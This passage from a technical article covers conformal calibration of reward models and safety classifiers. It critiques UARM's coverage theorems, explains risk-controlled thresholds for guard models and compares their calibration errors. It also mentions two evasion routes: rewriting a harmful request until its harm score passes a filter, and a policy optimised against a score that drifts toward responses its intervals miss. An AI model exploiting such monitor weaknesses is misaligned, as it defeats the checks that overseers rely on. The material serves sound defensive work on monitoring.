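CQR gave the shortest intervals even though it was fitted on only half of the training data, while the uncorrected methods used all of it. One reason is that it can shrink intervals that are too wide. Romano and colleagues also used cross-validation within the fitting set to choose which quantile levels to fit, and relied on the calibration step to restore coverage. None of the datasets contains language-model embeddings, on which the uncorrected methods could fall much further short of the target coverage.

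CQR adds the same $Q$ to every interval, so any difference in width between two responses comes from the fitted quantiles. If a model overfits so badly that its 5% and 95% quantiles coincide everywhere, CQR gives every response an interval of the same width. The average coverage is still correct, but the intervals are too wide for the recipe and too narrow for the advice on drug interactions.

The misses can also fall mostly on one side. To limit the misses on each side, a developer can sort the lower errors $\hat q_{\text{lo}}(X_i) - Y_i$ and the upper errors $Y_i - \hat q_{\text{hi}}(X_i)$ separately and take the $\lceil 0.95(n+1) \rceil$-th smallest of each. On average, at most 5% of labels then fall below the interval and at most 5% above it. In the experiments by Romano and colleagues, this lengthened the quantile network's intervals from 1.40 to 1.58. A developer who needs only a lower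 limit on the label can calibrate that end alone and allow the full 10% miss rate there.

### Coverage with one particular calibration set

The 90% coverage is an average over calibration sets as well as new responses. A developer has only one calibration set, and if its labels happen to be easy to predict, $Q$ is too small for every later response.

If the scores are independent and have no ties, the coverage achieved with a given calibration set follows the distribution of the $k$-th smallest of $n$ uniform random numbers. This is a Beta distribution with parameters $k$ and $n+1-k$. Its standard deviation is approximately

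$$\sqrt{\frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)}{n+2}},$$

which is 6.5 percentage points for 19 calibration responses, 3.0 for 100 and just under 1 for 1,000. With 19 responses, there is an 8% chance that the true coverage is below 80%.

*Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012) shows how to guard against an unlucky calibration set. The developer picks a slightly larger rank, so that coverage reaches the target with a stated confidence. With 1,000 calibration responses and a 90% target, the usual rank is 901. Using the 916th smallest score instead gives 95% confidence that coverage is at least 90%, and raises average coverage to about 91.5%. A simpler formula in the paper, based on Hoeffding's inequality, is more conservative and would raise the average to about 94%.

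This variation adds to the sampling error of a coverage test. With 1,000 calibration labels and 400 test labels, two standard errors are 3.5 points instead of 3, so a measured coverage of 87% is still consistent with a correct procedure.

Reward datasets often contain several responses to the same prompt. If some of these responses are in the fitting set and others are in the calibration set, the calibration errors will tend to be smaller than the errors on new prompts, so the developer should assign all responses to a prompt to the same set. For the guarantee to hold exactly on a new prompt, the calibration set should also contain only one randomly chosen response per prompt, and only one rating of it.

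### Why coverage for every input is out of reach

No method can guarantee conditional coverage for every distribution and still give useful intervals, because a finite sample contains no information about sufficiently rare responses.

Suppose a method guaranteed 90% conditional coverage using 1,000 labelled responses. Consider a set of very similar responses, so rare that a random response belongs to it with probability one in a million. The chance that the labelled data include any of them is at most 0.1%. Suppose everything else is fixed, but the ratings of these rare responses could either all be close to 3 or be spread evenly over a range of length $L$. The labelled data would be the same in both cases at least 99.9% of the time, so the method would nearly always produce the same intervals. In the second case, the intervals must contain 90% of the ratings, so their average length must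 be at least $0.9L$. The average must then be almost as long in the first case, where a short interval would have been enough. Since $L$ can be arbitrarily large, the expected length in the first case is infinite.

The same argument applies to any input that has zero probability of recurring exactly, because a small enough neighbourhood around it is always rare enough. A fixed prompt with a stock refusal is an exception, because the developer can collect many ratings of that exact text.

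A bounded rating scale does not help much. Vovk proves a version for a finite set of labels, in which each possible label must belong to the prediction set with probability at least $1-\alpha$. On a scale from 0 to 4, a 90% guarantee for every input would therefore require prediction sets to contain at least 4.5 of the five ratings on average.

Additional assumptions can make conditional coverage possible. For instance, if the distribution of labels changes smoothly between similar responses, the labels for one response help estimate the distribution for others like it. But the guarantee then depends on the assumption being true, and it is usually only asymptotic in the sample size.

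### Coverage within groups

The simplest achievable improvement is to calibrate each group separately. A developer sorts the calibration responses into groups, such as cooking and medicine, and computes a separate $Q$ for each. The rank argument then applies within every group, as Vovk proves. However, each group has a smaller calibration set, so its coverage varies more. With 50 medical responses, the standard deviation of medical coverage is about 4 percentage points.

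Calibrating each category separately works only if the categories do not overlap. A Spanish response about medicines belongs to both a language category and a topic category, and splitting the data into every combination soon leaves too few labels in each.

Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, solve this by restating what conditional coverage means. An interval has exactly $1-\alpha$ coverage at every input if and only if

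$$\mathbb{E}\Big[f(X)\,\big(\mathbf{1}\{Y \in C(X)\} - (1-\alpha)\big)\Big] = 0$$

for every function $f$ of the input. Requiring this for all functions is impossible in practice, but a developer can require it for a chosen class. If the class contains only constants, the condition is marginal coverage. If it also contains a function that is 1 for medical responses and 0 for the rest, coverage must be right among medical responses too.

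Their method replaces the single correction $Q$ with a function $g(X)$ from the chosen class. For overlapping groups, $g$ is the sum of the corrections for each group the response belongs to, so the response in Spanish about medicines gets the language correction plus the medical one. The method fits $g$ to the scores by minimising the pinball loss at level $1-\alpha$. This fit includes the new response with a guessed label, and the guess stays in the prediction set if its score is no larger than the fitted $g$. Repeating this for every possible label would be slow, so Gibbs and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm.

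The guarantee follows from the derivative of the pinball loss. At the minimum, a small change in the medical correction cannot reduce the loss, so a share $1-\alpha$ of the medical scores lies below $g$, apart from scores exactly on the fitted boundary. The new response's true score is included in the fit and exchangeable with the others, so it is below $g$ with the same probability.

For each group $G$ in a list of $|\mathcal G|$ groups, Gibbs and colleagues prove that coverage is at least $1-\alpha$ and, when the scores have a continuous distribution, at most

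$$1-\alpha+\frac{|\mathcal G|}{(n+1)\,P(X \in G)} .$$

With four groups and 2,000 calibration responses, a group that makes up a tenth of all responses has coverage between 90% and 92%. For a group that makes up only a hundredth of them, the upper limit exceeds 100%, so the intervals could be needlessly wide. A randomised version of the method gives exactly 90% coverage in every group.

Leaving the new response out of the fit is simpler, but the intervals then cover too few labels, as they do in ordinary quantile regression. In simulations by Gibbs and colleagues, the shortfall was noticeable even with only one group for every 20 calibration points.

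The class of functions can't be too rich either. If $g$ has at least as many parameters as there are responses in the fit, it can pass through every score, including the score of any guessed label, so the prediction set contains every possible label. This would happen to a developer who used all 4,096 features of a Llama-3 8B embedding with 4,000 calibration labels. Gibbs and colleagues add a penalty to handle richer classes. Coverage is then no longer exact, but the method can estimate how far it is from the target.

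Coverage in every neighbourhood of embedding space would make the interval right on average for responses similar to a given one. Barber and colleagues prove that, with $n$ labelled examples and at least $2n+1$ dimensions, this is no easier to achieve than coverage in arbitrary groups of the same minimum size. For a 4,096-dimensional embedding, that rules out useful intervals with up to 2,047 labelled examples. With a few thousand labels, it seems better to seek coverage within each of a short list of topics and languages.

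### Coverage under a changed mix of inputs

The method of Gibbs and colleagues also keeps its coverage when new inputs arrive with probability proportional to $f(x)$ times their old probability, for any non-negative function $f$ in the chosen class. In the earlier example of cooking and medical prompts, a change in the mix lowered marginal coverage from 90% to 82.8%. If the class contains both topics, coverage stays at 90% for any mix of the two.

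This protection holds only for weightings within the class, and only if the distribution of labels people give each input stays the same. A policy in training writes new kinds of response within each topic, a change that topic weights cannot represent. Weighted conformal methods can correct for one known shift outside the class, and adaptive methods adjust the intervals as new labels arrive.

Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, applied the same framework to remove false claims from language-model answers. With ordinary marginal calibration, the filtered answers were correct much less often for subjects that were probably rare in the model's training data. On medical questions, filtering with a standard confidence score under a fixed 90% guarantee kept only 24% of the claims on average. A score tuned for the purpose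 raised this to 39%.

Cherian and colleagues then let the stated probability vary between prompts and chose it so that most answers kept at least 70% of their claims. The stated probabilities ranged from 50% to 85% and matched the observed shares of fully correct answers. Accepting a lower probability may also suit reward scores, because a narrow interval with accurate 70% coverage can be more useful than a 90% interval that spans most of the scale.

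### Intervals that count quantile bins

Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling (UARM; Pan and colleagues, June 2026) uses a different calibration step. Its reward model predicts $K+1$ quantiles, $\hat q_0(x) \le \dots \le \hat q_K(x)$, at the levels $0, 1/K, 2/K, \ldots, 1$. Each gap between neighbouring quantiles is a bin that should contain a fraction $1/K$ of the labels. For each $m$, let $J_m(x)$ be the shortest run of $m$ neighbouring bins.

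For example, with $K = 5$ and quantiles of 0.5, 2.0, 2.6, 3.0, 3.3 and 4.0, the shortest runs are:

| Number of bins | Shortest run | Width |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3.0, 3.3] | 0.3 |
| 2 | (2.6, 3.3] | 0.7 |
| 3 | (2.0, 3.3] | 1.3 |
| 4 | (2.0, 4.0] | 2.0 |
| 5 | (0.5, 4.0] | 3.5 |

The score of a calibration response is the smallest $m$ for which $J_m$ contains its label:

$$s(x,y) = \min\{m \in \{1,\ldots,K\} : y \in J_m(x)\}.$$

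Here a label of 4 has a score of 4, and a label of 3 has a score of 2 because the bins exclude their lower end. UARM takes the $\lceil(1-\alpha)(n+1)\rceil$-th smallest score as $\hat m$ and gives each new response the interval $J_{\hat m}$.

CQR corrects every interval by the same number of rating points, whereas UARM corrects by a number of bins. An extra bin is narrow where the model predicts agreement and wide where it predicts disagreement, so the correction adapts to the response. This helps when the fitted quantiles are roughly right. But UARM's score can take only $K$ values, so there are many ties. With $K = 5$, four bins of a well-calibrated model cover 80% of labels, so a 90% target requires all five. A large $K$ avoids most of this over-coverage.

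### Labels outside the outermost quantiles

If the label in the example is 0, none of the five runs contains it, so the set in the definition of the score is empty and the score is undefined. The pinball loss does not determine where the outermost quantiles should be, so new labels may well fall beyond them. A label of 0, which marks a harmless response in PKU-SafeRLHF, is outside every run even if $\hat q_0$ is exactly 0, because the bins exclude their lower end.

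How an implementation handles these cases decides whether the guarantee holds. Suppose 15% of labels lie outside the outermost quantiles and the target is 90%:

- Capping the score at $K$ gives a coverage of at most 85%, because no interval can extend beyond the outermost quantiles.
- Dropping these responses from the calibration set gives about 76.5%, which is 90% of the remaining 85%.
- Assigning a score of $K+1$ and defining $J_{K+1}$ as the whole scale preserves the guarantee. But since more than 10% of the scores are then $K+1$, every response gets the whole scale as its interval.

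CQR avoids this problem because it can extend an interval past any fitted quantile, so it is the safer default for a model that may have overfitted.

### The two coverage theorems

The marginal coverage theorem of Pan and colleagues uses the rank argument and assumes that the calibration responses and the new response are exchangeable. But the proof also requires the runs to be nested, with $J_1$ inside $J_2$, $J_2$ inside $J_3$, and so on. They list this condition only for their conditional theorem, through an assumption that the reward distribution has a single peak.

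This can fail when raters are divided. Suppose $K = 4$ and the quantiles are 1.0, 1.2, 3.0, 3.3 and 3.6. The shortest single bin is $(1.0, 1.2]$, but the shortest run of two is $(3.0, 3.6]$. A label of 1.1 has a score of 1, yet if $\hat m = 2$ the interval excludes it. The proof counts this label as covered, so actual coverage can be below the target. The fix is to output every value whose score is at most $\hat m$, and to keep the whole-scale rule above for labels outside the quantiles. The output may be in separate pieces, but the rank argument holds without any assumption about peaks.

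The conditional theorem is asymptotic. It states that there are two errors $\gamma$ and $\zeta$, both shrinking to zero as the calibration set grows, such that

$$P\Big(P\big(Y \in J_{\hat m}(X) \mid X\big) \ge 1-\alpha-\gamma\Big) \ge 1-\zeta .$$

With enough data, coverage is close to the stated level for all but a vanishing share of responses. This does not contradict the impossibility result, because the theorem assumes more than exchangeability. It requires that the calibration and test responses are independent draws from one distribution, that the label distribution has a single peak, and that the fitted quantiles converge to the true ones.

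The proof starts from the convergence of the quantiles, which means that a run of $m$ bins contains a share of about $m/K$ of the labels, except on a shrinking set of inputs. The calibrated number $\hat m$ must then settle near $(1-\alpha)K$, so a run of $\hat m$ bins contains a share of about $1-\alpha$ of the labels for almost every response.

The theorem's conclusion follows mostly from its assumption about the quantiles. If they were correct for nearly every response, the uncorrected 5% and 95% quantiles would already give nearly 90% conditional coverage, so the theorem mainly shows that the calibration step does not make an already good model worse.

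The assumption also cannot hold on coarse rating scales. It requires the share of labels at or below the $k$-th fitted quantile to be close to $k/K$. In the earlier example with 45% of the ratings tied at 3, this share jumps from 35% to 80% at that rating, so no value has 60% of the ratings at or below it. All three of the paper's datasets use coarse rating scales, so the theorem does not support treating an interval's width as a reliable measure of uncertainty for each response.

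### What the offline experiment measured

Pan and colleagues tested UARM on HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF. They held out 20% of each training set for calibration, evaluated on the original test sets, and set $\alpha$ to 0.1. They ranked the test responses by each method's uncertainty estimate, which for UARM is the interval width. The main measure, $R^2@50$, is the share of label variance that the point predictions explain among the half of responses with the lowest uncertainty.

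| Dataset | UARM | Best baseline | Which baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.543 | 0.527 | TorchNaut and MCNF |
| UltraFeedback | 0.794 | 0.770 | CLEAR |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.985 | 0.955 | MCNF |

TorchNaut is the noise-fed network that Kelen and colleagues trained on CRPS. MCNF uses normalising flows, which turn simple random noise into a flexible distribution. CLEAR calibrates estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. UARM also had the lowest mean squared and mean absolute error on its selected half in all three datasets. The results table has no standard errors, so it is hard to tell whether a lead of 0.016 on HelpSteer is more than chance.

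Another weakness of the comparison is that each method is scored on a different half of the responses. $R^2@50$ equals 1 minus the mean squared error divided by the variance of the labels in the selected half, so for a given error, a method scores higher if it selects responses whose labels vary more. On UltraFeedback, UARM's mean squared error was 0.383 and CQR's was 0.406, a difference of 6%, but their $R^2@50$ values were 0.794 and 0.623. These figures imply a label variance of about 1.86 in UARM's half and 1.08 in CQR's, which accounts for most of the gap in $R^2@50$.

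All three measures depend only on the order of the widths, so they do not support the abstract's claim that UARM significantly improves the calibration of reward models. The main text reports no coverage rate, average interval width or CRPS for any method, and refers to an appendix for dataset statistics and implementation details. The claim that UARM's intervals contain 90% of labels therefore rests on the marginal coverage theorem, which leaves a condition unstated and its scores undefined.

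Counting how many test labels fall inside their intervals would show whether labels beyond the outermost quantiles are a serious problem. This test would be easy to run on HelpSteer, which has about 35,000 training labels. A 20% calibration set would contain roughly 7,000 of them, so chance variation in that set would move the coverage by only about 0.4 percentage points.

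## Calibrating safety classifiers with yes-or-no labels

Prediction intervals suit graded ratings, but most safety classifiers predict a label with only two values, 0 for safe and 1 for harmful. A prediction set for such a label can be {safe}, {harmful} or both, which gives little information. If a classifier's probability of harm is correct, its 90% prediction set is {safe} when that probability is at most 10%, {harmful} when it is at least 90%, and contains both labels in between. A response with an 11% chance of being harmful therefore gets the same set as one with an 89% chance.

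Marginal coverage is also a weak guarantee when harm is rare. If 2% of prompts are harmful, a filter that outputs {safe} for every prompt covers 98% of the labels and misses every harmful prompt.

A developer can get more from a calibrated probability, a threshold that limits how much harm gets through, or a prediction set that identifies doubtful cases for a reviewer. *Distribution-free binary classification* (2020) covers the theory connecting prediction sets, confidence intervals and calibration for yes-or-no labels.

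### The Brier score is CRPS for two outcomes

Suppose a classifier gives a response a probability $p$ of being harmful. The predicted cumulative distribution is then $1-p$ everywhere between 0 and 1. If the label is safe, the perfect forecast is 1 over that range, so the gap is $p$. If the label is harmful, the perfect forecast is 0 there, so the gap is $1-p$. Squaring the gap and integrating over a range of length one gives

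$$\mathrm{CRPS}(p, y) = (p-y)^2,$$

which is the Brier score. A score of 0.9 costs 0.01 if the response turns out to be harmful and 0.81 if it turns out to be safe. If the true probability is $\pi$, reporting $p$ instead raises the expected score by $(p-\pi)^2$.

Like CRPS in general, the Brier score barely penalises a model for ignoring rare outcomes. Predicting 0% when the correct probability is 1% raises the expected score by only 0.0001. The logarithmic score, however, is infinite if a harmful prompt had a predicted probability of zero. In the comparison of guard models in *Safety Reconstructed*, Llama Guard 4 had a better average Brier score than a constant prediction of 50% (0.127 against 0.25), but a far worse logarithmic score (1.69 against 0.69). It must have made some errors with extreme confidence, and the Brier score limits the penalty for each error to 1.

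### When quantiles still apply

As with QRM's safety attribute, the quantiles of a yes-or-no label only restate a probability. Quantile regression becomes useful when the label has more values, as with the four severity grades in PKU-SafeRLHF. Some benchmarks discard such detail. ToxiGen, a dataset of statements about social groups, has human toxicity ratings from 1 to 5. To build a benchmark of content moderators, *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) turned ratings of 4 and 5 into "flag" and 1 and 2 into "do not flag", and dropped the statements rated 3. The dropped statements are probably the hardest to classify, so error rates on the rest may be too low.

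The share of a panel that calls a response harmful is another suitable label. Suppose a classifier scores two groups of responses at 0.2. In the first group, 20% of raters call each response harmful. In the second, all raters call the same 20% of responses harmful and nobody objects to the rest. With one rater per response, 20% of the labels are "harmful" in both groups, and no test on those labels can tell the groups apart. With panels of 20, the 5% and 95% quantiles of the share are 5% and 35% in the first group, but 0% and 100% in the second. A developer would want to handle the groups differently, perhaps by adding a warning in the first case and improving the classifier in the second.

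### A threshold that limits missed harm

A safety filter needs a threshold, and the most natural requirement is that the filter miss at most a stated share of harmful items. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) shows how to meet such requirements by extending conformal prediction from controlling coverage to controlling the expected value of any bounded loss that moves in one direction as the threshold rises. For a harmful item, the loss here is 1 if its score is below the threshold and 0 otherwise. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to language-model outputs. It thresholds the probability that an output is safe, so the version below reverses the direction.

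1. Collect $n$ items that people have labelled harmful and that had no influence on the classifier.
2. Compute the harm score of each one.
3. Let $M(\lambda)$ be the number of these items that score below $\lambda$, and choose the largest threshold that satisfies
$$\frac{M(\lambda)+1}{n+1} \le \varepsilon .$$
4. Block every new item that scores $\lambda$ or higher.

With 199 harmful items and a limit of 5%, $M+1$ can be at most 10, so at most nine items may fall below the threshold. This makes the threshold the 10th smallest score. If the items are exchangeable and there are no ties, a new harmful item gets through with a probability of exactly 10/200, or 5%, by the same rank argument as for CQR.

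A 5% limit needs at least 19 harmful items, and a 1% limit needs at least 99. With fewer, the only valid choice is to block everything.

If the classifier scores a response repeatedly while the model writes it, the relevant score is the highest one, since crossing the threshold once is enough to stop the response. Schirmer and colleagues calibrate their monitor this way, so the limit applies to whole responses rather than single tokens.

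Like conformal coverage, this limit is an average over calibration sets. With 199 harmful items, the true miss rate has a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points around 5%, and has a 46% chance of exceeding 5% for a developer's particular set. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) describes a stricter rule by Tong and colleagues, the Neyman-Pearson umbrella algorithm, which picks a lower-ranked score so that the limit holds with high probability. In the example, the 5th smallest score keeps the miss rate below 5% with 97% confidence and lowers the average miss rate to 2.5%. The 6th smallest would give slightly less than 94% confidence.

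Neither rule limits false alarms. If a classifier's scores were random numbers, the procedure would still hold missed harm to 5%, but only by blocking about 95% of safe items. A claim about missed harm therefore means little without the false-alarm rate at the same threshold.

Schirmer and colleagues tested controlling missed detections only on mathematics, where the "unsafe" outputs were incorrect solutions. The miss rate stayed at the level they set, but strict limits produced many false alarms. On harmful text they controlled false alarms instead, and the share of harmful outputs caught depended on the classifier. A model trained to detect harm token by token caught nearly all of them on one dataset, while Llama Guard caught less than 80% of successful attacks in a set of red-teaming conversations. The limit on missed detections should also hold on harmful text, but they did not measure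 how many false alarms it would produce there.

The meaning of a percentage limit also depends on its denominator. *CORA* (2026), a method for agents that operate mobile phones, limits the harmful actions the agent carries out, as a share of all the actions it proposes. If only 1% of proposed actions are harmful, a limit slightly above 1% would require almost no blocking, because carrying out every action gives a rate of 1%. *CORA* also describes its 1% setting as ensuring that no more than 1% of autonomous actions are harmful. This is too strong, because if the agent carries out half of the proposed actions, 1% of the proposals can be 2% of the actions carried out.

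### Which harmful items the limit covers

The 5% limit assumes that harmful items in deployment are exchangeable with those in the calibration set, so it may not hold if the mix of harmful items changes. The number of safe items does not affect the limit, because the procedure never uses them.

Suppose the threshold misses 2% of direct requests for harmful help and 32% of disguised ones, and one calibration item in ten is disguised. The overall miss rate is 5%. If half of the harmful requests in deployment are disguised, the miss rate rises to 17% with the same classifier and threshold. The assumption that deployment requests resemble the calibration set fails more badly when someone rewrites a request until its harm score is low enough to pass.

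A developer can also break the assumption when collecting the data. Reviewers often look only at what a filter has already flagged, and harmful items from that source all have high scores. A threshold calibrated on them would seem to miss 5% of harm, but that figure leaves out everything the old filter overlooked. The calibration set has to include harmful items found by other means, such as random checks of unflagged traffic. This takes many checks when harm is rare, about 20,000 to find 199 harmful items at a rate of 1%.

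Label errors have the opposite effect. If ten of the 199 items labelled harmful are really harmless and have the lowest scores, they use up all the permitted misses. The threshold is then set at the score of a harmless item, which causes many more false alarms.

### Sending doubtful cases to a reviewer

Adding a second threshold, calibrated on safe items, lets the filter give each item a prediction set. With 999 safe items and a 5% limit, this threshold is the 50th largest score, so at most 49 of them score above it. Suppose the threshold from harmful items is 0.15 and the one from safe items is 0.80. The filter releases items below 0.15 and blocks those above 0.80. The rest have both labels in their prediction set and go to a person for review. On average, the filter releases at most 5% of harmful items and blocks at most 5% of safe ones without review. This resembles the fixed band from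 0.3 to 0.9 described earlier, except that labelled data now determine the ends of the band.

The procedure does not limit the reviewers' workload. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certify or Refuse*, point out that a system can keep errors among its automatic answers below a limit by answering almost nothing, so they also require it to answer a minimum share of cases automatically.

Reviewing a model's least confident decisions helps more when more of its errors are among them. Hu ranked the decisions of six general-purpose language models by confidence and removed the least confident half. For Gemma-2-9B, the error rate on the remaining half was 8.4%, compared with 17.3% on all items. For OLMo-2-7B, it was 24.7%, so even if a reviewer checked the least confident half, about a quarter of the remaining decisions would be wrong.

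### Recalibrating the score

A calibrated probability is more flexible than a fixed threshold because it lets operators weigh different consequences. They usually get one by keeping the classifier and fitting a function that maps its scores to observed frequencies.

Temperature scaling fits a single number $T$. If $z$ is the difference between the "unsafe" and "safe" logits, the new probability is $\sigma(z/T)$, and the developer chooses the $T$ with the best logarithmic score on held-out labels. Fitting one parameter needs little data, and Hu used about 700 labels per model. The fitted temperatures ranged from 2.7 to 9.0, all above 1, so every model was overconfident. A raw score of 0.99 becomes 0.85 at the lowest of these temperatures and 0.62 at the highest. Expected calibration error fell by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. Hu fitted and tested on different halves of the same pooled benchmarks,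 so this does not show that the fitted temperature would work on new kinds of content.

Temperature scaling leaves a score of 0.5 unchanged and preserves the order of the scores, so it cannot correct a classifier that is biased towards one answer. Llama-3.1-8B, the model with a fitted temperature of 9.0, flagged 85% of benign items. The fit could not shift its scores towards "safe", which is probably why it flattened them all towards 50%. Platt scaling, $\sigma(az+b)$, adds a second parameter, $b$, that allows this shift.

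Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score never means a lower probability of harm. It sorts the labelled items by score and merges neighbours wherever the frequency of harm would otherwise fall. For example, if four items in ascending order have the labels 0, 1, 0 and 1, the middle two merge and the fitted probabilities are 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. The method can fit any increasing curve, but it typically needs a thousand labels or more, and it is unreliable at the lowest and highest scores. If the 50 lowest-scoring items are all safe, it gives items with similar scores a probability of harm of exactly zero, although 50 safe items are compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%.

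Venn-Abers prediction makes that uncertainty visible by fitting isotonic regression twice for each new item, once with the item labelled safe and once with it labelled harmful. Suppose nine labelled items have the same score as the new one, three of them are harmful, and the regression doesn't need to merge them with items at neighbouring scores. The two fits give probabilities of harm of 3/10 and 4/10. With 900 such items, 300 of them harmful, they would give 33.3% and 33.4%. If the data are exchangeable, the probability from the fit that used the item's true label is calibrated at any sample size, but nobody knows in advance which fit that is. A wide gap between the two probabilities shows that there are few labels near that score.

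All of these methods need both yes and no labels from the traffic the classifier will see, with harmful items in the same proportion as in that traffic.

### What a score of 0.9 means when harm is rare

Benchmarks often contain as many harmful items as safe ones, while real traffic may contain 1% or less. Suppose a classifier is calibrated on balanced data, so that 90% of items with a score of 0.9 are harmful. The odds of harm at that score are 9 to 1. If the scores of harmful items and the scores of safe items each keep their own distribution, only the starting odds change, and

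$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)},$$

where $\pi$ is the old share of harmful items and $\pi'$ the new one. Here the starting odds go from 1 to 1/99. The new odds are 9/99, or 1 to 11, so the probability of harm is 1/12, about 8%. To mean 90% in this traffic, a score would have to be 0.9989.

Many texts share the score 0.9, and when safe texts become more common, a larger fraction of those texts are safe. The probability that a text with that score is harmful therefore falls, even though whether a given text is harmful does not depend on what other people write.

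The correction is easy to apply if the developer knows the new base rate. But it assumes that harmless messages in live traffic resemble the harmless items in the benchmark, and they may look quite different, because the benchmark's designers chose many of those items to look suspicious.

A threshold set to limit the share of harmful prompts missed still does so when the base rate of harm changes, but the share of blocked prompts that are harmful changes. For example, if a threshold catches 95% of harmful prompts and blocks 10% of safe ones, then among 10,000 prompts with 100 harmful ones, it blocks 95 harmful and 990 safe prompts. Fewer than one in eleven blocked prompts is harmful.

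Hu compares models by their expected loss, $(1-\pi)\,\mathrm{FA} + \pi\lambda\,\mathrm{Miss}$, where $\pi$ is the base rate of harmful content, FA the false-alarm rate, Miss the miss rate and $\lambda$ how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. When harmful content is rare, OLMo-2-7B has the lowest loss of the models compared, with a false-alarm rate of only 9.8% but a miss rate of 54%. The comparison leaves out the option of using no filter. With 1% harmful content, OLMo-2-7B has a lower loss than no filter only if a miss is at least 21 times as bad as a false alarm. That may well be true for serious harm, but an operator should decide it explicitly.

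### What expected calibration error measures

Most published results use expected calibration error (ECE), and many papers compute it from the classifier's confidence in its own decision, $\max(p, 1-p)$, rather than from the probability of harm. With $B_b$ for the items in confidence bin $b$,

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{|B_b|}{n}\,\big|\,\text{accuracy}(B_b) - \text{average confidence}(B_b)\,\big| .$$

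This version can hide opposite errors. Suppose a classifier gives 100 items an 80% probability of harm, and 60 of them are harmful. It gives another 100 items a 20% probability, and none are harmful. Its confidence is 80% in every decision and 160 of its 200 decisions are right, so its ECE is zero even though both probabilities of harm are 20 points too high.

ECE is not a proper score either. On a balanced benchmark, a constant prediction of 50% has an ECE of zero, so ECE should be reported with a Brier score or a miss rate. In Hu's ranking of five models, OLMo-2-7B had the lowest ECE, 12.7%, and by far the highest miss rate.

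Hu also reports ECE separately for harmful and benign items, with 3% and 73% for Llama-3.1-8B. These figures mostly reflect the model's tendency to flag nearly everything. Even a perfectly calibrated classifier would look miscalibrated when measured this way, because among the items it scores at 0.8, it is right about every harmful one and wrong about every benign one.

### Measurements on current guard models

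Overconfidence in guard models is a familiar finding. Hongfu Liu and colleagues examined nine guard models on twelve benchmarks in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024). According to Hu's summary, the study documented overconfidence and tested temperature scaling and other corrections that need no retraining.

*Safety Reconstructed* contains the broadest recent comparison, testing its new guard model, LLaDA-Guard, against twelve others on seven benchmarks. LLaDA-Guard compares how well the labels "safe" and "unsafe" each explain the text, instead of predicting a verdict directly. Three benchmarks consist of prompts, three consist of prompts with responses, and the seventh, PHTest, contains only harmless prompts that look suspicious. The table shows some of these models, with an added column that averages the six benchmarks other than PHTest.

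| Guard model | ECE, seven benchmarks | ECE without PHTest | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 8.75% | 7.7% | 0.085 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 9.51% | 9.8% | 0.098 |
| WildGuard 7B | 10.91% | 8.8% | 0.104 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 12.74% | 13.7% | 0.127 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 13.84% | 12.2% | 0.113 |
| Granite Guardian 3.0 2B | 25.77% | 19.2% | 0.207 |

LLaDA-Guard ranks first with or without PHTest, though its own developers ran the comparison. The order of the other models depends on which benchmarks are included. Without PHTest, Llama Guard 3 drops from second to fifth of the thirteen models. Granite Guardian's average error is high in large part because its error on PHTest is 65%. Error often varies more between benchmarks than between models. Llama Guard 3's error was 2.5% on one set of responses and 26.6% on another, so an average over seven benchmarks is a poor guide to the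 error in any one deployment.

Results were similar on Hu's benchmark, which uses about 200 balanced items from each of seven datasets. Four guard models averaged an ECE of 13% on datasets with no documented overlap with their training data, compared with 20.5% for the six general-purpose models. The guards also raised fewer false alarms, but two of them missed 34.5% and 50.2% of harmful items.

Calibration is worse when the test data are of a kind the model has never seen. In *CorrectGuard*, Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) trained separate models to predict whether a guardrail's decision was correct, for use where privacy rules prevent people from reading the inputs. They used 13 safety and security datasets and held out each in turn. The three guardrails were right 58% to 69% of the time on average. The best ECE for the predicted probability of a correct decision was 20.6%, compared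 with 30.7% for assuming that the same guardrail was always right. These figures describe confidence in another model's decisions, so they are not directly comparable with those in the table.

The predictions were more useful for ranking. Faulkner and colleagues could keep between 24% and 36% of each guardrail's decisions, those predicted most likely to be correct, with an error rate of at most 10%. They took these figures from the test results, so the 10% is an observed rate, not a guaranteed limit. They also advise against treating the probabilities as estimates of accuracy in production.

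*ProbGuard* (Huang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reports much lower calibration errors, but for a different label. ProbGuard uses a language model's token probabilities over the first few steps of a response to predict how likely the finished response is to be unsafe. The label is the share of 16 sampled continuations that a judge model, trained by the same researchers, classifies as unsafe. Across nine combinations of language model and dataset, ProbGuard's ECE ranged from 0.7% to 9.9%. According to the abstract, ProbGuard had the best calibration in all nine, but another method had a slightly lower ECE in one (9.4% against 9.9%).

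The comparison favours ProbGuard because it was trained on this label and most of the other methods were not. The label is also noisy. In one setting, shares based on 16 continuations differed from shares based on 128 by a root mean square of 0.071. The square of that difference, 0.005, is about a third of ProbGuard's Brier score of 0.014 in the same setting. Because the label is a share rather than a yes or no, a developer could fit quantiles to it and report how far the share is likely to be from the prediction. Huang and colleagues do not do this.

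## How optimisation against the score lowers coverage

Optimising a policy against the score can lower an interval's marginal coverage, because it can favour responses whose labels fall outside the interval. If the interval has exact conditional coverage, its coverage will hold however strongly a developer optimises the policy.

Let $m(x)$ be the probability that the interval misses the label of input $x$, where $x$ is the whole prompt and response. Coverage under a policy $\pi$ is then

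$$1 - \mathbb{E}_{X\sim\pi}\big[m(X)\big].$$

With conditional coverage, $m(x)$ is at most $\alpha$ for every text, so its average is at most $\alpha$ whatever the policy writes. If the intervals have 90% marginal coverage alone, $m(x)$ could be 0 for nine tenths of the original policy's responses and 1 for the rest, and a new policy might write only responses where $m(x)$ is 1.

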